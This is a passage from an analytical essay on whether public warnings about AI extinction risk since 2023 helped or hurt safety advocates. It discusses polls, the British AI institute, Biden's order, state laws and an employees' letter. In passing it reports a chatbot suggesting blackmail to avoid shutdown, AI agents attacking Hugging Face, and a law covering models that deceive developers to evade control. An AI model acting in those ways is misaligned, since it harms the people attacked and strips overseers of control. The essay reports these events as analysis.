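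Data centres come nearest to being a party issue, but a slim majority of Republicans also oppose having them nearby. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about building them in their area, and 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities of voters against having one in their community. The reasons people gave the researchers were mostly about water, noise and electricity bills, and only 13% mentioned a general distrust of AI and its makers. Neither the extinction statement nor a quieter version of it would probably have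 made much difference to people with these local concerns.

The idea of a populist revolt does not fit Republican voters well. In the October ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. MAGA Republicans were also the group most in favour of building data centres, at 53%. Bannon, Kremer and Hawley present themselves as champions of the MAGA base, but so far most of that base sides with the president. Politicians on the right are split between populists and business allies, while Republican voters seem to be split by how loyal they are to Trump.

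That gives Trump unusual power to decide whether AI risk becomes a party issue. In September he responded to calls for a slowdown by calling AI safety fears a "hoax", a word he has often used about climate change, and the campaign for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" to help China. This is the closest parallel so far to the climate precedent, and it followed directly from public warnings by Amodei and others. Had they kept quiet, he would have had less to attack. Yet within weeks he signed an accord with the same company heads, and in an ABC poll in October, after he had been using the word "hoax" for weeks, 54% of Republicans still said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

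## Whether quiet work was still possible after ChatGPT

Anyone who thinks the warnings made AI risk a partisan issue still has to say what people should have done instead in 2023. The usual answer is that they should have worked quietly, which can mean at least three things.

### What "quiet" could have meant

Quiet work could mean no public campaign, only private conversations with officials, researchers and company heads. Any one person or organisation could still choose that in 2023, and many did, but the field as a whole could not because nobody was in charge of it. The Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky and the Center for AI Safety each acted on their own, and Hinton could have given interviews whatever the others decided.

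Quiet work could also mean speaking publicly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and unreliable software instead of extinction. Anyone drafting a bill or a briefing could do that, but they couldn't control what their readers already had in mind. Before he signed his order on AI, Joe Biden watched a Tom Cruise film at Camp David one weekend in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, told reporters that if Biden hadn't already been worried, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune).

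Finally, quiet work could mean keeping the links between donors and policy staff out of sight. By 2023 it was too late for that. Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its own website, and its page on the OpenAI grant had a section disclosing relationships. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier on the advisers to the Bletchley summit, linked to that section. The connections were public but remained obscure until somebody had a reason to look. Concealing the grants would have made the eventual story much worse.

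The remaining option for quiet work was private advice, given in restrained language by people whose funding anyone could look up. The British and American governments both took such advice in 2023, when AI was constantly in the news.

### How Britain got its institute

Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reports that Britain set up the institute's forerunner, the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, soon after the pause letter. Ministers modelled it on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit and gave it £100 million to start with. They wanted a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, which no other G7 government had.

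The taskforce got access to those models through a private meeting on 24 May, when Rishi Sunak received Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they talked politely about the economy until Sunak surprised them by raising the risks. He persuaded all three to let the government test their models before release, an agreement no other country had. An open letter could hardly have secured this, because the agreement depended on a prime minister being able to ask three chief executives in person.

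It is less clear why he raised the subject. TIME's sources say he asked the three why they had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety didn't publish it until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have mixed up two events. The joint statement in UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, mentions "existential threats". So the subject had reached Downing Street before the extinction statement was published, though by then the pause letter had been public for eight weeks.

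Sunak announced the deal at a London technology conference in June and used the warnings to justify it, whether or not they had given him the idea. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us", he told the audience.

Officials and companies then had to work out what "early or priority access" meant. The officials asked for the models' weights (their trained parameters). The companies refused, partly because other governments would then have asked for the same. The officials found that they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. The companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Most of this happened out of public view, and it is the best example of quiet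 work achieving what its advocates promise.

Reporters noticed that some of the people involved came from the networks that the early caution had built. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), published two days before the Bletchley summit, reported that Paul Christiano, a member of the taskforce, had been working for OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to the company. At the time he was also advising the funder and living with its executive director. The government department responsible did not answer when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Citizens made a similar complaint about an adviser on leave from an investment company that two of DeepMind's founders had backed. Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* gave Sunak credit for holding the summit but noted criticism of its narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus.

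None of this stopped the institute. The UK Government made the taskforce permanent on 2 November, and the institute survived Sunak's defeat in the 2024 election. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, still chairs the institute, and its director is a former AI adviser to the prime minister (AI Security Institute).

People inside government, and people they recruited, supplied the expertise and access and did the negotiating. ChatGPT and the warnings made the subject worth a prime minister's time. We can't tell from the dates how much ChatGPT and the warnings each contributed to that, because the taskforce came after both.

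### Who wrote Section 4

Many more people contributed to Biden's order. His Cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned executives and civil society groups about it over several months (Fortune (2023)). Good Morning America reports that Barack Obama helped behind the scenes and met congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, to discuss regulation.

The RAND Corporation helped write Section 4, the part of the order closest to AI risk, which required developers to report their safety tests. The fullest public account comes from a hostile source, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). In a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, he pointed out that Matheny had acknowledged the help days before Biden signed the order. A spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but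 Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

The match is suggestive but doesn't show who influenced whom. When Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, the White House had been at work for months, so he could have been recommending what officials already intended. Although RAND did its drafting in private, his testimony was public, so anyone who followed the subcommittee could have learned what RAND wanted.

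According to *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote the American government's strategic plan for AI in 2016, then founded CSET, a research centre on technology and security, in 2018. People who favoured private persuasion admired this kind of expert work. It produced a plan in 2016, while similar work in 2023 contributed to a legal duty on the most powerful AI companies. In between, AI had improved enormously and a president had become alarmed about it. RAND could give Biden's staff good wording for an order, but it probably couldn't have made him want one.

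Section 4 also avoided apocalyptic language, calling the systems it covered "dual-use foundation models", a term from security policy. Cruz still called the federal safety standards "woke" and presented the whole section as a plan to control speech. He also attacked it over RAND's funding, writing that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a year, while The Daily Beast gives a figure of $25 million. He wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and named Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic when Matheny had already stepped down. But few voters had heard of RAND's part in the order, so Cruz could describe it in his own way.

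The order was also easy to undo. In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that it "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Private advisers can persuade a president, who can issue an order alone, but a law needs majorities in both chambers. By September one of the senators whose support they needed was demanding the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order.

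### The case for staying out of public debate

Rohin Shah made the best case for a personal version of quiet work. He told the LessWrong discussion that he had chosen small, detailed conversations because he expected public debate to get worse. He didn't think he could improve that debate much, since he considered himself a less gifted persuasive writer than Yudkowsky and thought his views were less likely to spread. He had published a newsletter on alignment research since 2018, and he joined DeepMind in 2020 largely to advise people making important decisions or make such decisions himself. He thought the plan had worked but warned that there would be little public evidence of that.

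Shah may well be right, but nobody outside can check. His success also depended on having joined DeepMind more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Someone who decided in April 2023 to advise decision-makers would have been competing with many lobbyists and consultants who had just taken up AI. Shah's plan worked for him as an individual, but it had assumed slower change, with the community's demands growing gradually as more people were convinced.

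Others have concluded that the field had too many people talking to experts. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the non-profit Palisade Research to help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. He later decided that such research was plentiful and that the field needed people who could explain it to everyone else, and he now appears in viral videos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. The money created a pipeline of people into laboratories, think tanks and government, so private persuasion had ample resources.

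Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, gives a reason to regret the louder approach. She thinks the flood of money into the opposing camps has polarised the field, so that officials either embrace "AI safety" or push back against it, while civil rights get too little attention. She is probably right about the recent spending, especially on elections. But the money was already causing trouble when its recipients were quiet. In October 2023 Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence through the fellows it funded. Two years later David Sacks made the opposite complaint, that the same funder had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign, while the funder said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" (Fortune (2025)).

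His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is weak evidence of what donors' money achieved. If they paid to make Americans afraid of extinction, they had little success, since the public still ranks extinction last among its worries about AI.

Public debate about AI would also have gone on without the people who wanted to keep quiet. Chatbots were behaving strangely, ethics researchers were attacking the companies, and cinemas were showing films about rogue AI. If everyone who took the risk of extinction seriously had stayed silent, journalists would have asked other people to explain these events. An organisation could reasonably decide that others were better at answering journalists, but quite a few of the people worried about extinction had to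 answer.

The hardest problem with working quietly after ChatGPT was that access to governments came with public attention. Sunak met the three company heads because AI was in the news, and reporters looked into who was advising him for the same reason. Governments that had done little before ChatGPT acted within months of its release, but their advisers could no longer expect privacy. Critics of the warnings seem to have in mind advisers with the influence of 2023 and the obscurity of 2016, but that combination was probably never available.

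People could still do a more modest kind of quiet work, advising governments privately while disclosing who paid them and keeping speculation out of legal texts. RAND did much of this, and so did the people who built Britain's AI Safety Institute. If nobody had published the open letters on AI risk, such work would probably have gone more slowly in Britain. In Washington, Biden's executive order might have attracted a little less hostility, but Trump would still have revoked it.

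### What has stayed out of party politics

Some work has continued through 2025 and 2026 without becoming a party cause, most clearly the testing of models by governments. The British institute kept its core work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control under its new name, partly by framing that work as security and giving up bias and freedom of speech, the topics most likely to start a political argument. Hogarth insisted that the institute had focused on security "from the start", but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked it to study AI's effects on society, and that it had invited grant applications on those subjects.

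The American centre, CAISI, has also kept testing models under voluntary agreements since the change of president. In May 2026 its parent agency announced new agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release, then took the announcement down (CIO Dive). Whatever the reason, the removal left this work less public than most advocates of quiet work would want.

A month later Trump signed an order on AI and security. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, says the order is voluntary in form but sets up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release. In October 2024, Biden had asked the American institute to work with the same agency on classified tests. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the new order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, since much of the government's expertise is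 there. A Republican administration that had mocked "safety" thus ended up with testing arrangements close to the Democrats', under a different name. Secrecy probably helped, because opponents can't easily campaign against classified benchmarks.

But the order also shows that safety advocates aren't the only people who can work privately. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology figures, and the version he signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government 30 days with a model but requires nothing of them (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The public played little part in the change, and people with direct access to the president got their way.

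Standards work has had a different kind of protection, because the companies take part. In early 2024 the Biden administration set up a consortium of about 200 organisations to advise on testing models, managing risks and watermarking AI-made content. Nover lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the members. Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 that same year, so companies that fight a binding law may still be glad to help write technical guidance, since they can influence it from inside and face no fines for ignoring it.

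These efforts rarely require anything of a company that it hasn't agreed to, which probably explains their calm better than their low profile does. The British institute is well known and holds regular discussions with the largest laboratories, but it can't block a release. It often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that its tests can identify dangers but can't rule them all out. He also said it is hard to avoid needing good relations with the companies in a voluntary system. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, sees the same problem in the safety movement, where he thinks many people are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

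Irving said the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. Britain still has no law requiring companies to hand them over.

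## What public attention gained, set against what it cost

Since 2023 the people worried about AI risk have gained staff, money, laws in three states and allies inside the AI companies. The warnings explain only part of these gains, because models also improved enormously in those years, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into other people's computers. As with the harms, a gain counts as an effect of publicity only if the warnings made it larger or made it happen sooner.

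### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that about 500 more worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The number of researchers who list "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles rose from 45 to more than 300 over roughly the same period.

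Policy work grew faster than technical work, as we would expect if interest from politicians and journalists was drawing people in. But the fivefold rise is probably exaggerated. The analysis puts the long-run growth of non-technical work at about 30% a year. At that rate, 500 people in 2025 would imply about 230 in 2022, so the 2022 count may have missed more than half of the people working then. Growth did speed up around 2023, though a steady trend since 2010 also fits the data well. Even if there had been a clear jump, we couldn't tell from it whether people came because of ChatGPT or because of the warnings, which began four months later.

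The figures for donations are patchier. Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2023 at about $46 million, and EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that all philanthropists gave between $110 million and $130 million in 2024. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. FAR.AI, a research institute, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

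Most of this growth probably has little to do with the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn as early Anthropic investors. Both cared about AI risk before 2023, and better models have presumably made them richer. The starting point was also low because the collapse of FTX had just removed a large donor. Publicity may have brought in new donors, but these totals don't separate them from old ones.

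### Scientists and company promises

Of the gains from public attention, public statements by senior scientists owe the most to the warnings, because the open letters gave the scientists something to sign. Better models probably did more than the warnings to change scientists' minds, but scientists who worry only in private do little to reassure others that speaking up is safe. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant argued that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, because AI risk had become a "semi-respectable" concern, especially among top researchers. That concern is still not the consensus. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

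Companies also began to publish safety policies, Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. Both promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when a model crossed a set threshold. The Bletchley summit put pressure on companies to explain themselves, so the warnings probably helped. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI two years before the warnings, and people already inside the companies wrote the policies. Transformer credits safety researchers inside the laboratories with winning computing power for alignment research, but also reports the worry that companies use such work for "safetywashing" while continuing to build stronger models.

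That worry looked better founded after February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a pledge is least likely to apply when the race is closest, which is when others would most want it to. Voluntary promises therefore rank near the bottom of the gains, however much attention they received when companies made them.

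### New York and Illinois

Laws are harder to abandon. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain its passage. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed changes that Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes as a complete rewrite, and legislative leaders strengthened her version somewhat. She signed the original bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

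The amended RAISE Act follows California's SB 53 closely. It lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, and its fines are lower (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). From 1 January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish a safety framework, and developers of any size will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will register the largest developers, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced her own enforcement team in November. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will independently evaluate advanced systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

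Washington's retreat seems to have helped here. Hochul signed eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and told her followers that she cared about protecting them from AI's harms and the federal government didn't. The state senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January.

Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House had passed it by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from a model helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control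 of its frontier developer or user". Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers loss of control, the part of AI risk that critics most often call science fiction.

The Illinois law also requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference from the laws of California and New York. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's other requirements. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, points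 out that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would make subjective judgements without any national standard (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

The law passed in May, and Pritzker signed it five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. According to Dougherty, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, gave other examples of real harm: a mass shooting he called AI-inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had judged too dangerous a cyberweapon to release to the public. More capable models and misuse therefore explain the urgency better than the letters of 2023 do. The warnings do more to explain the law's content, because its list of catastrophes comes from California's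 bills, which people worried about AI risk had helped to write.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in its October report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. Congress could still override all three laws, and the bill it has been rewriting began as an attempt to limit such laws.

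### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including Dario Amodei's (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026)). By early August it had 1,324, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own laboratory (Willison (2026)).

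The signatories asked for less than some headlines suggested. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. The 2023 letter had called on laboratories to stop at once, and no major laboratory did.

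The smaller request also deals with the problem that undid Anthropic's pledge. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that cooperation between companies, and eventually governments, needs groundwork in advance, or it will come too late or through much worse methods. OpenAI said in a statement that the world would need to slow AI's progress at some point and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government.

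The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had linked to its own agents a week earlier, best explains the letter's timing. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Better models explain why the letter is about AI that automates its own development, a subject that would have sounded remote in 2023. Public warnings may have taught some of the signatories to take the danger seriously, but so did twenty years of private persuasion, which helped send people into these companies. Supporters of the early caution can fairly credit it with some of those signatures.

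### Buying an audience

By 2026 some safety groups had moved beyond open letters and were paying for videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley that required established content creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One of them had previously made videos about romance novels. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

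The reach of AI risk warnings is easy to measure. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One of its paid collaborations got 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of AI, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

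Nobody has published a measured effect of these videos on opinion, votes or laws. A view may last only a few seconds, and people who watch science videos may already share the concern. Even the presenter of a successful video can remain unconvinced. Hank Green, whose programme ControlAI sponsored, takes the worry seriously enough to give it airtime but says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The controlled experiments on extinction headlines suggest that any effect on a typical viewer would be small.

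Competition for viewers also rewards the most frightening version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views, but someone who sees only the title will get a poor idea of the experiment.

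A more serious harm is violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though those posts don't show what motivated the attack. In late 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had reportedly made. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence. Still, a warning that everyone may die will reach some unstable people if it reaches enough people, and private briefings carry much less of that danger. Violence is one of the few harms that quieter campaigning would clearly make less likely, however much public attention ChatGPT had drawn to AI.

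### Comparing like with like

A law should count for more than an insult, and a duty that an attorney general can enforce should count for more than a company's promise. The table lists each kind of harm beside the most comparable gain, and includes harms that the warnings may not have caused.

| Kind | Cost | Gain | What remained in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The "doomer" label, charges of fearmongering | Scientists, company heads and employees willing to sign warnings | Both |
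| Political money | Leading the Future | Public First and its allies | Both, and the pro-regulation side spent more on the midterms |
| State law | The veto of SB 1047 | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Disclosure rules, and audits in Illinois from 2028, but no duty like SB 1047's to take reasonable care |
| Federal law | Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty | The same duty, for fifteen months | Voluntary testing and an unenforceable accord |
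| Official language | "Safety" dropped from the institutes' names | "Superintelligence" on the agenda with China | The new names and the new dialogue |
| Company policy | Anthropic's weaker pledge | Published safety policies | Policies that companies can rewrite |

Anyone who counts the repeal of Biden's order as a cost of publicity also has to count the order as a gain. The veto of SB 1047 left California no worse off than in 2022, when it had no such law either. Both outcomes disappointed advocates, but they are costs of publicity only if a quieter campaign would have won a rule and kept it. The three state laws now in place make that harder to believe, because they all passed after the backlash had begun.

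Some of the retreat was reversed within two years, although the binding duty hasn't returned. The organised opposition looks more durable, but its investors would probably have built something similar without the warnings. The laws are the most durable gains, though the warnings only partly caused them.

### A calculation with invented numbers

How costly publicity looks depends heavily on how much attention AI would have had without it. Suppose that we can measure public attention to AI on a scale from 0 to 100, and make three assumptions:

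- The warnings catch half of the attention that AI doesn't already have.
- Each point of attention they add costs advocates one unit of influence, because it brings new opponents into the argument.
- The warnings also turn a fifth of all attention to AI towards catastrophe, and each point turned that way gains advocates one unit, through new laws, staff or allies.

All of these numbers are invented.

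| Invented case | Attention without warnings | Attention with warnings | Cost | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI would have stayed obscure | 10 | 55 | 45 | 11 | Loses 34 |
| ChatGPT had already made AI prominent | 90 | 95 | 5 | 19 | Gains 14 |

When AI is obscure, warnings create most of the attention and so are to blame for most of the opposition. But when AI is prominent, opponents are already active, and warnings mainly change what people argue about.

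The weak point is the assumption that turning attention towards catastrophe provokes no extra hostility. Andreessen's use of the passage about airstrikes shows that it can. Suppose that each point turned towards catastrophe also causes harm equal to some fraction of a unit. In the prominent case there are 19 such points and the warnings have a margin of 14 units, so they still do more good than harm unless that fraction is above 14/19, or about 0.74. The calculation doesn't give the real fraction, but it shows that a critic of the 2023 warnings can't just point to the total hostility towards AI rules, and has to argue that the extinction message itself provoked nearly as much harm as the good it did.

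The world of 2014 resembled the first row and the world of spring 2023 was much closer to the second.

### What resists weighing

Effects on timing are the hardest to count as a gain or a loss. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, the delay between the veto of SB 1047 and later laws hardly matters, but a lasting partisan split would matter a great deal. If they are two years away, the delay could be the greatest harm, and the split might never have time to do its damage. Warnings may also have brought the danger nearer by advertising the technology, as Landau-Taylor and Marcus argue, but nobody has a good estimate of how many months nearer, if any. There is also no simple way to weigh an earlier arrival against the gains in researchers and laws.

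Lessons from older movements raise the same difficulty. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which changed British public opinion despite enormous commercial interests. But Transformer notes that the campaign's founding committee formed in 1787, the Act banning the trade passed in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. Success at that pace would come too late to be useful if AI timelines are short, though it would be a triumph if they are long.

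Most of the documented hostility and most of the figures come from the United States. Transformer credits safety advocates working within European regulatory bodies with championing the AI Act's requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. That is a success for private persuasion, though the EU has since delayed other parts of the law. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws to regulate it, up from 62% in 2023, but people's use of chatbots over those two years may explain some of the rise.

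The effect on China could matter more than anything in the table, but it is almost entirely unmeasured. Chinese officials signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and agreed to a dialogue on AI in 2026. They may have been responding to the scientists' warnings or just seen a reason to keep talking to Washington. The same warnings could have persuaded Beijing that AI was worth racing for.
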